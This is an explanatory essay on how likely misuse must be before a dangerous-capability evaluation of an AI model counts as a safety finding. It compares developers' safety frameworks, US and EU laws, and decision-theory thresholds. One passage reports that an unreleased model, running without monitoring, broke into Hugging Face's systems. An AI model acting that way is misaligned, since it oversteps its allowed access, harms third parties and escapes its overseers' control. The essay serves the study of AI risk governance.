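# How likely misuse must be before a dangerous-capability evaluation counts as a safety finding

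## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation show, and when is the result a safety finding?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The harms that get the most attention are attacks with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and outside firms and government institutes run others. A result is a safety finding if it obliges someone to add safeguards, delay or restrict the release, or report what the test found. Other results go into a technical report and nothing changes. Developers and outside testers disagree about which results count as safety findings, and much of the disagreement is about how likely misuse has to be.

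Careful readers could disagree about whether a result in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a safety finding. Beam is an open-weight language model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. Reflection AI tested it on the 107 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which virology experts wrote to cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer scores only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. Beam got 52% right, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a separate test of 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that could be used as weapons, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, compared with an expert reference score of 31%. Reflection AI nonetheless rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", reasoning that the model adds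 nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already offer.

Other developers have instead added safeguards on evidence that was no more conclusive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer has committed in advance to stronger safeguards.

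The 52% score doesn't show what a would-be attacker can already do with a search engine or the other twelve models, which a reader inclined to agree with Reflection AI would want to know. It also doesn't rule out that Beam's answers would get such a person past an obstacle in the laboratory, and a reader inclined to treat the score as a safety finding would ask whether anything does.

### From a test score to a harm

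For a model's ability to end in harm, roughly five things have to be true:

1. The model can do the task, or the part of it with which an attacker needs help.
2. It does so better than the tools the attacker already has.
3. Somebody wants to use it for this purpose.
4. That person gets past the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on what goes into and comes out of the model.
5. The attempt succeeds in the physical world or on a real network.

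The improvement in step 2 is called uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. A threat model connects the steps by describing who would misuse the model, how they would do it, and what harm would result.

Most tests address the first step. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts current practice into three methods. Automated assessments give the model questions or multi-step computer tasks. They are easy to repeat but leave out the back-and-forth of a real misuse attempt. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to make the system produce harm, and the result depends a good deal on who they are and what resources they have. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, so they address step 2. All three methods depend on elicitation, which is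 the evaluators' effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators did not try hard enough to elicit it.

Beam's evaluation includes more than a question test, but it covers the steps unevenly. For step 1, it includes the knowledge scores and two computer-based tasks with DNA sequences. Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts on one of these tasks, though Reflection AI notes that passing does not establish that anything would work in a laboratory. For step 4, it includes a refusal test, in which Beam refused about 65% of 398 high-risk biological requests, more than all but one of the other models. That rate applies to users who don't modify the model. It is weak evidence about determined users because, as Zhang points out, people who hold a model's weights can switch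 off external filters and train the refusals away.

In step 2, Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero on a rubric written by experts. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. No group worked without a model, so the trial cannot directly measure uplift over a search engine. The zeros are still some evidence of low uplift, because a person who scores zero with a model's help cannot have gained much from it on that rubric. But one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If one capable person could cause the harm, the typical participant's score may be the wrong measure. The trial also did not test people with laboratory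 training, who are the most likely to benefit from the troubleshooting knowledge in the virology test.

Beam's evaluation does not measure step 3, nor does it measure step 5, since no participant did any laboratory work. Such gaps are normal because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, legal limits and the danger of publishing harmful information lead researchers to use harmless substitute tasks. Some experts hold that getting equipment, obtaining controlled materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices, whatever information a model provides.

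A high score on one step does not necessarily predict high scores on the others. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain for hazardous knowledge, resistance to an automated adversary over several turns of conversation, and how usable the content was once a model complied. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models gave answers that were no less usable once they complied. The automated judge gave much higher scores than human experts did, so the results can be used to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. They also leave out what the user intends and whether harm follows.

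The gap between score and harm can be put as arithmetic. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the ways it could happen. For one kind of actor, the expected harm that a release adds is approximately

attempts × share that get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success × size of the harm.

The virology score is a reason to think that the third factor may be above zero. It puts no number on that factor and says nothing about the rest. (The formula also simplifies: a model could raise the number of attempts by persuading people that they might succeed.)

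### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Evidence on these steps comes at different times and from different methods. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) arranges it in three stages, each with its own question about a system X and a malicious use Y.

The plausibility test is whether X can be used to do Y even once. Testers usually check this by red-teaming, done by people or by other AI systems, which is fairly quick and can take place before release. They do not have to see the model do Y, since success at a similar task may be enough. For example, a system that can generate novel harmless chemical formulas might plausibly design harmful ones. Goldstein and Sastry concede that the threshold for "plausible enough" is a judgment, with no standardized measurement. They suggest borrowing the safety margin from engineering. Testers may treat Y as plausible if the model falls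 short of it by less than further training or better tools could make up. This makes the judgment less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the size of the margin.

A negative result at this stage is harder to interpret than a positive one. The two authors call this the capability elicitation problem, and their example is a model that performed better when the prompt told it to take a deep breath. If such a small change can matter, a red team that fails to get dangerous help has shown only that its own methods did not produce any.

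Performance is how well X does Y. It includes reliability, cost, ease of use and improvement over other methods, because these decide whether a bad actor would bother. Researchers assess it with experiments, fixed sets of questions, and models of the system's value to an attacker. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry cite, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often. Few malicious uses can be tested this directly. Researchers can't ethically give a new system to a propaganda agency to see what happens, or build a pathogen that a model has designed.

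Observed use concerns whether people do Y with X in practice and, if so, who does it, how often and in what form. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their own services, journalists, open-source investigators and incident databases. It can correct mistaken guesses about motive. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks, and the threat that emerged was instead criminals using encryption to hide. But covert misuse often escapes detection, the cases that come to light may not be typical, and past misuse may not predict how people will misuse a more capable model. When a model's weights are open, the developer also has no service to monitor.

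Beam's virology score is hard to place in this scheme. The test uses a fixed set of questions, a method that belongs to the performance stage. But it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so as evidence about weapons it supports a claim of plausibility, since the model does well at something close to the dangerous task. Much of the confusion over such scores probably comes from treating a precise measurement of a related skill as an equally precise measurement of the harmful one.

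Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to rely on any single stage, because each leaves some uncertainty. They do not say how much evidence, at which stage, should require a developer to act.

### Five standards for a safety finding

The positions that people take on that question come down to five standards. The right-hand column applies each of them to Beam's virology score.

| Standard | A result counts if | Beam's virology score |
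|---|---|---|
| Possibility | the model can contribute to the harm at all, or evaluators cannot rule out that it can | Counts. The knowledge is relevant and no test excludes harmful help. |
| Plausible-pathway | someone can set out a causal route from the capability to severe harm, by an identified kind of actor | Counts if the route holds up, for example a trained biologist whose virus cultures keep failing. |
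| Marginal-uplift | the model measurably improves on what the actor could already do with other tools | Does not count on this evidence. Other open models score about as well, and there is no comparison with a search engine. |
| Likelihood | harmful misuse is probable enough, given its severity, the actors and the safeguards | Undecided. The score is one input among several. |
| Observed-misuse | people are known to have misused such a model in this way | Does not count. A test score is not a case of misuse. |

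The two halves of the possibility standard carry different burdens of proof. Evaluators must demonstrate that "the model can contribute". Under "evaluators cannot rule it out", however, a result counts as a finding unless there is evidence that the capability is absent, which the elicitation problem makes very hard to supply. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger telling Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". Supporters of the standard see this as the reason to act on doubt, since the alternative is to wait for the harm. That same month, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. If no developer can rule out harm for any strong model, every strong model produces a finding, and the label no longer helps distinguish between them.

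The marginal-uplift standard avoids this, but its result depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection AI makes a serious argument that withholding Beam would do little to hinder an attacker who can download GLM-5.2, which scored 60.7% on the pathogen test, compared with Beam's 61%. But all 13 models scored above the expert reference on that test, and comparing them with one another would not show whether they have all passed a dangerous level.

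The standards are not cumulative, because misuse can be observed without demonstrated uplift. In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues report confirmed use of AI by attackers, mostly to speed up or scale existing methods. They judge that AI's contribution to the rise in data and credential theft appears limited and is likely secondary to other causes. These cases meet the observed-misuse standard, but someone who requires measured uplift could accept all of them and still consider the question open.

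### What follows from the classification

When a result counts as a safety finding, the developer's options depend on whether the model is available only internally, to vetted users, through a public service, or as downloadable weights. A developer that runs the model as a service can add filters, watch for misuse, limit access to verified users, or withdraw the model later. It can also decline to release the model to the public. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic, which did this with its Mythos model over cyber concerns. Developers usually disclose such findings in a published account of the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

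A developer loses most of these options on the day it releases open weights. It cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, so it can use a later finding to warn others but not to restrict the model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes from the uncertainty over whether attackers or defenders gain more that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward", and it makes safe release depend on the surrounding ecosystem as well as on the model. Reflection AI faced similar uncertainty and asked instead whether Beam would add to the existing risk.

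When a result does not count as a safety finding, the release goes ahead on the planned terms. The developer may still publish the scores and test again with stronger methods. Reflection AI published its scores and has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models. Counting too few results as findings can put a dangerous model in circulation, permanently if the weights are open. Counting too many can lead to restrictions that hamper medical research, because much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also serves that research.

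## What do developers' safety frameworks and the law require?

Many AI developers have published policies on what they will do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists twelve such companies. The first policies appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt one. Typically the company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards if a model reaches one. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring parts of this practice.

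Few of these texts fit just one of the five standards, because a company can consider the likelihood of misuse at several points. When it writes a threshold, it can choose a capability level at which it expects attacks to become more likely. When it judges a test result, it can consider how probable misuse of this particular model is. When it judges its safeguards, it can estimate how much risk remains with filters and monitoring in place. If the company considers likelihood only when judging its safeguards, every model that reaches the threshold produces a safety finding, however few people would misuse it. But a very capable model may produce no finding if the company already considers likelihood when judging the test result.

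### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm.
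2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale just given.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

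OpenAI's "plausible" criterion requires only a route to the harm, which is weaker than the everyday meaning of the word, that an event has a fair chance of happening. The criterion matches the plausible-pathway standard almost word for word, and "net new" adds a form of the marginal-uplift standard. None of the five criteria requires a probability, so a route that hardly anyone would attempt could meet them all.

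OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis. One, AI self-improvement, concerns models that speed up AI research and has little to do with misuse. The thresholds for the other two are as follows.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without a human. |
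| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without a human, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal. |

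In OpenAI's framework, High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. For Critical, OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

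OpenAI did consider likelihood when it wrote these thresholds. It describes the risk associated with the High threshold for biology as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state actors. OpenAI assumed in advance that a model which helps novices this much would lead to more attacks, so testers only have to measure the help. That seems sensible, because a laboratory can test a model's advice but not the intentions of terrorists. However, it makes every later finding depend on OpenAI's forecast. If novices fail because they lack equipment, however good their instructions are, a model could cross the threshold and barely change the number of attacks.

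The wording also does not specify how many novices the model must enable. The definition could fit both a model that enables one novice in ten thousand to produce a working weapon and one that enables most novices to do so, although the risks would be very different.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model covered by its safety framework before deploying it. It sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores at which a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or call for deeper research, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still regards the result as a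 lower bound on what people might later elicit.

The framework gives the probability of misuse no explicit role in this decision. The relevant uncertainty is about the model's ability, and OpenAI has tended to resolve it cautiously. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI acted on the same basis in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra.

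This resembles the second half of the possibility standard, but it is less sweeping. A company can rarely rule out that a capable model could contribute to an attack, but it can much more often rule out that the model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own. With a demanding threshold, a company can therefore act on doubt without treating every release as a finding. This benefit shrinks as models improve, because more of them come close enough to the threshold to leave doubt about whether they meet it. OpenAI also notes that some of its tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish that a model has it, so a high score on one of them only removes a reason for reassurance.

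Developers explicitly estimate likelihood when they judge their safeguards. OpenAI commits to evaluating "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capability, the threat model, the evidence on the safeguards, and the existing risk from other companies' models. In some circumstances, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protection.

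For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors will stop them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Each argument is a claim about probability, and the framework suggests evidence for each, such as what resources a red team needs to find a jailbreak, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, or how many new accounts a banned user can open undetected. OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but publishes no figure for how much may remain.

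So an evaluation result at OpenAI counts as a safety finding before anyone has to estimate how likely misuse is. The later estimate affects how much OpenAI has to do.

This framework may not last much longer. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the document. It cited the evidence about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That model was running without monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

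No rewritten version appears to have come out since. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical under the existing cyber threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify" a new practice, in which a developer presents a structured argument that a training run is safe enough to continue. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage from training to public release. These changes mostly concern what a model might do on its own before release, and they do not obviously alter the standard for misuse.

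### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind includes likelihood in its thresholds. Its policy defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protection. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation in September. It covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in that version used much the same wording.

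"Additional" makes this a marginal standard, because harm that would have happened anyway does not count. "Expected" makes it a likelihood standard, because expected harm depends on probability. "At severe scale" is harder to interpret, because it could describe either the event or the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths and the certainty of 100 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths. Only the first might count if the event has to be severe, but either both or neither would count if the expected harm has to be severe. The phrase also contains no number, so Google DeepMind has to decide how much additional expected harm is enough.

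In principle, this formula fits the purpose better than OpenAI's thresholds because it refers directly to expected harm, the quantity that matters. But evaluators can't work out expected harm from a test score alone, because no capability test measures how many people will attempt an attack. Google DeepMind's evaluators probably have to rely on a prior judgment that a certain amount of help to a certain kind of actor would be enough. If so, the two companies' procedures differ less than their wording does.

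The next version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 from April 2026, adds "tracked" levels below the critical ones. In September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described such levels below Google's limits for weapons and for misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. With any single threshold, a result just below the line has no consequence. An intermediate level eases this problem.

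Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its weapons thresholds according to whom a model could help. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, stronger safeguards applied once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A higher threshold covered substantial help to state weapons programs. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic training in producing known weapons. CB-2 covers significant help to more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, in producing novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

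"Significantly help" belongs to the marginal-uplift standard, and neither threshold depends on how many people would try. The bigger change is in how Anthropic responds to a positive result. Under version 2.2, crossing a threshold triggered a defined set of safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic issues Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk by considering capabilities, threat models and safeguards together. It also no longer promises to pause development when safeguards are inadequate if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's policy now gives likelihood a larger role and commits the company to a less definite response to a positive result.

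Meta set a stricter test in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which OpenAI credits as a partial source for its own five criteria. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. If the model gave significant but not decisive help, Meta would place it in a lower tier and withhold its release but keep working on it. The word "uniquely" means that marginal uplift is not enough for the top tier unless the model is necessary to carry out the scenario. Taken literally, this would exclude two companies' models from the top tier if each could supply the missing step, because neither would be unique.

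### The law in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's compliance framework uses the phrase "foreseeable and material risks" and the figures of 50 fatalities and $1 billion. This severity threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When it presented the compliance framework, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

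Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, which is a much lower standard than probable. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, though the act doesn't specify a percentage. Together, the two words set a standard close to the plausible-pathway standard, plus a small requirement of likelihood. The model's contribution must also be material, but the model need not be the only cause, so the act covers cases that Meta's unique-enablement test would exclude.

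The act also excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is a limited marginal-uplift test that compares a model's information with what websites and textbooks provide. A developer could not use it to discount a model's advice merely because other AI models give the same advice, an argument that was a large part of Reflection AI's reasoning about Beam.

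SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, to follow that framework, and to report serious incidents. The law defines which risks the framework must cover, but it does not specify when a test result counts as a safety finding, and each company chooses the level of capability at which it will act.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the probability of the harm, its size and the burden of avoiding it, so applying the ban would have required judging how likely the harm was. The final version dropped the ban and largely follows California's approach.

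The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Its definition refers to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, at a scale that can spread through the economy. A Code of Practice describes how a provider can comply. OpenAI's compliance framework shows how one company interprets it:

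- OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for cyberattacks, for loss of control over a model, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- It sorts models into risk tiers, which it describes mainly by capability. The middle biological tier repeats the High threshold almost exactly. The middle cyber tier adds an actor that the Preparedness Framework leaves out, since it refers to substantial uplift for "small organizations".
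- It then considers the scale and probability of the harm that would remain with safeguards in place, and adds a safety margin. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protection.
- It records why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

European law explicitly makes probability a factor, mostly after the test, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework contains no numerical limit for that decision.

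### A precedent from biological research

The US government faced a similar problem in biology long before it arose for AI. Some experiments that help scientists understand a pathogen could also help someone make it more dangerous. A 2012 policy required federal funding agencies to identify "dual use research of concern" in the work they paid for, and a 2014 policy extended this duty to the institutions doing the research. The definition covered life-sciences research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture or national security. A broader policy followed in 2024, and in May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it.

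"Reasonably anticipated" applies to what the research will produce. The misuse doesn't have to be likely, as long as someone *could* misapply the results. A reviewer had to judge whether an experiment was likely to yield, say, a more transmissible virus, but did not have to estimate whether a terrorist would ever use one. People who want AI evaluators to consider realistic misuse might cite this standard, but it doesn't support their position.

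Applied to AI, this rule would require reasonable confidence that the model has the capability, but only the possibility of direct and serious misuse. It would be stricter than OpenAI's practice because doubt about the capability would not be enough, but more permissive about evidence because it would not require a comparison with existing tools. The analogy is limited because a virology experiment has a specific product that reviewers can consider in advance, while a general-purpose model can help with thousands of tasks that nobody has listed.

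The 2014 policy also required outside approval. The institution's own committee decided whether the research was of concern, but the federal agency that funded the work then had to approve a plan to reduce the risk. No company framework described here gives an outside body comparable power.

| Text | Closest standard | Where likelihood enters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Plausible-pathway combined with marginal-uplift; possibility when the capability is in doubt | In choosing the threshold, and again in judging safeguards |
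| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Likelihood, in the form of additional expected harm | In the wording of the threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Marginal-uplift | In the assessment of overall risk |
| California, SB 53 | Plausible-pathway with a modest requirement of likelihood | In the definition of the risks to be covered |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Likelihood | Mostly in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
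| US dual-use research policies (2012 and 2014) | Possibility, for the misuse itself | In predicting what the research will produce |

### Criticisms and the developers' reasons

Fortune (2025) reported that several safety and security experts commended OpenAI for voluntarily publishing its April 2025 update, while others objected to its contents.

One objection is that the criteria leave out risks that are hard to measure. There is a practical case for requiring measurability, since a threshold without a test will never trigger anything. But a risk can then drop off the list because it is difficult to study, even if it is large. Nuclear and radiological weapons are a good example. OpenAI moved them from its tracked categories to a research list, partly because a bomb requires fissile material and special equipment, and partly because nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified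 setting. The point about fissile material is a reasonable argument that misuse is unlikely. The point about classification concerns OpenAI's access to evidence and has no bearing on how big the risk is. (The company still trains its models not to help with such weapons, and it plans to work on the question with national security officials.)

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and handles the risks through usage rules and misuse investigations. It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions and do not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but does not think this excuses OpenAI. He points out that the first version's Critical threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act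 on a belief. Such a model could plausibly contribute to severe harm, whatever society does in response.

Google DeepMind introduced a manipulation threshold five months later, which suggests that a company can at least write one. OpenAI now includes harmful manipulation in its compliance framework, but it calls the approach exploratory and does not yet list manipulation among the risks whose probability it estimates. OpenAI may be right that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing before release, but that would be a stronger reason to choose different safeguards than to have no threshold.

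Critics also object that the companies approve their own thresholds and results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and reviews the test results. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside testers take part if OpenAI considers it warranted and suitable testers are available. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about Google DeepMind. The analysis judges version 3.1 an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin, with continued reliance on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

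Developers have some reasons to keep these decisions internal. A detailed biological threat model could help an attacker, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact its published results to protect safety or intellectual property. These reasons justify withholding some details from the public, but they do not explain why a government institute or an auditor with suitable clearance could not see those details and have a say in the decisions.

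An auditor with full access could check that OpenAI fixed its indicative scores before testing and that the Safety Advisory Group received a report. It would be much harder to check whether assistance was "meaningful" or whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimized a risk. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether the one fairly successful Kimi K3 user in Reflection AI's trial is evidence of meaningful assistance to novices, and OpenAI's definition would not settle the disagreement.

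OpenAI says such decisions need a holistic view of the evidence, including how robust each test is, and it warns against treating its examples of safeguards as a "definitive checklist". This is a good argument against basing a decision on a single score, because tests go out of date and better elicitation can change a result. It is less convincing as a reason not to state what share of novices would have to succeed, or what probability of severe harm the company would accept. A company could give approximate figures for both and still use judgment when applying them.

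In November 2026, OpenAI itself complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable rules. It proposed shared capability thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders could probably check a perplexity score more easily than a claim about meaningful assistance. But the score measures general ability and doesn't show who might misuse a model, for what purpose, or how likely they would be to succeed.

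## How does the severity of the harm change the likelihood required?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and California's legislature all call for some judgment of risk, but none of them says how likely harm must be before a developer has to act. Decision theory offers a way to calculate that threshold from the downsides of acting, the size of the harm, and the share of the harm that acting would prevent, and the threshold falls as the harm gets worse.

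### The threshold for acting

Suppose that a developer can respond to a test result at a cost of C. If it does nothing, there is a probability p of a harm of size L, so the expected cost is pL. If it responds, it pays C for certain and prevents a fraction r of the expected harm, which leaves (1 − r)pL. Responding is cheaper when C + (1 − r)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to

p > C / (rL).

Weather forecasters call a version of this rule the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone worried about ice on a road can pay C for protection or risk losing L. The protection is complete, so r is 1 and the threshold is C/L.

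The more severe the harm, the lower the probability needed to justify safeguards. As an invented example, suppose that filters and monitoring cost $10 million and prevent half the expected harm. If the harm is an epidemic that would cost $10 billion, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 0.2%. If the harm is a computer intrusion that would cost $100 million, the threshold is 20%. A 2% probability would therefore justify the safeguards for the epidemic but not for the intrusion.

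The required probability also depends on whose losses L includes. Most of the harm from an attack falls on people other than the developer. A developer that counted only 1% of the $10 billion as its own loss would require a probability of 20%, whereas the threshold for society as a whole is 0.2%.

An attacker who can easily switch to another model will do much of the damage anyway, so r, the share of expected harm that filters prevent, will be small. If r were 5% instead of 50%, the threshold for the $10 billion harm would rise from 0.2% to 2%. This is one reason to consider marginal risk, the additional risk over earlier technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers put marginal risk at the center of their reasoning.

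### What a positive test adds

A test result doesn't supply p directly. Imagine 1,000 models, of which ten really do give attackers uplift. This is a prior probability of 1%. A test with 90% sensitivity gives a positive result for nine of the ten. If the test also has a false-positive rate of 20%, it gives a positive result for 198 of the other 990. Only nine of the 207 positive results are correct, or about 4.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

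(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.043.

Uplift leads to harm only if somebody attempts an attack and succeeds. If real uplift leads to the harm one time in ten, and a model without uplift adds no risk, the probability of harm is 0.1% before the test, about 0.43% after a positive result, and about 0.013% after a negative one. The probability after a positive result is more than twice the threshold for the $10 billion harm but far below the threshold for the $100 million one.

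| Size of the harm | Threshold | Before the test (0.1%) | After a positive result (0.43%) | After a negative result (0.013%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | Do nothing | Act | Do nothing |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | Act | Act | Do nothing |

No capability test can change the decision for the $100 million harm. Even if the developer were certain that the model gave uplift, the probability of harm would be 10%, half the 20% that the rule requires. To change the decision, the developer would have to learn something about the attackers, such as that many more of them were trying.

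If the harm would be $100 billion, the developer should act before it has any result, and only a negative result would justify not acting. This matches the second half of the possibility standard. Someone who holds that standard may have thought carefully about likelihood and concluded that the harm is large enough to justify acting on a small likelihood. The negative result must also come from a good test. If the test detected only half the models with real uplift, the probability after a negative result would still be about 0.063%, three times the threshold.

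The "one time in ten" is the least certain number here. Developers skip estimating it when they use a model's capability as a proxy for risk, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as common. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists two questions as unresolved: how far capability assessments can inform decisions about risk, and how to fit them into broader risk models. Numerical risk models are an attempt to supply the missing estimate.

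### Negligence and the cost of error

US courts have used similar reasoning about precautions. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. The barge sank with nobody aboard to notice the leak, because its attendant had left the previous afternoon. Hand (1947), the judge in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the severity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. The ban in New York's original RAISE bill would have required a similar judgment about AI.

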